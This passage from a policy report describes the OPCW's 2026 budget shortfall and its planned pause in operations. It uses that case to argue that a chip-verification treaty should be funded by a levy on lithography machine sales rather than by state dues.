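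Dallafior said she had instructed every branch of the Secretariat to pause operations from 1 December and review its plans for 2027 (speech quoted in Sputnik, *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作*, 2026). The pause could interrupt the destruction of Syria's newly discovered munitions. Koblentz warned in October, in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026), that the American funding halt was putting such work at risk.

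The shortage came on quickly. In 2024 the OPCW collected 94.6 per cent of that year's dues. But its reserve of €8–9 million covers only five or six weeks of spending, so the OPCW could not make up for one large missing payment.

Even before the crisis, members had approved only 210 industrial inspections for 2026 to keep the budget from growing. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the Executive Council, India argued that the OPCW could have afforded 241 within the same budget. India (2025) later urged the Secretariat to return to that number in 2027.

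A chip treaty that copied the OPCW's funding model would be more vulnerable to nonpayment. The United States and China would each owe about a fifth of the dues, and they would also be the states inspectors most needed to visit. Either could halt inspections by withholding its dues, without formally ending cooperation.

A levy on lithography machines would be safer. ASML sold nearly €22 billion worth of machines in 2024, so a levy of half a per cent of the price would have raised about €110 million, close to the estimated cost of the whole system. The makers could pay it directly to the verifying body when they registered each machine. Sales rise and fall with the chip industry, so the body would need enough in reserve to last at least a year.
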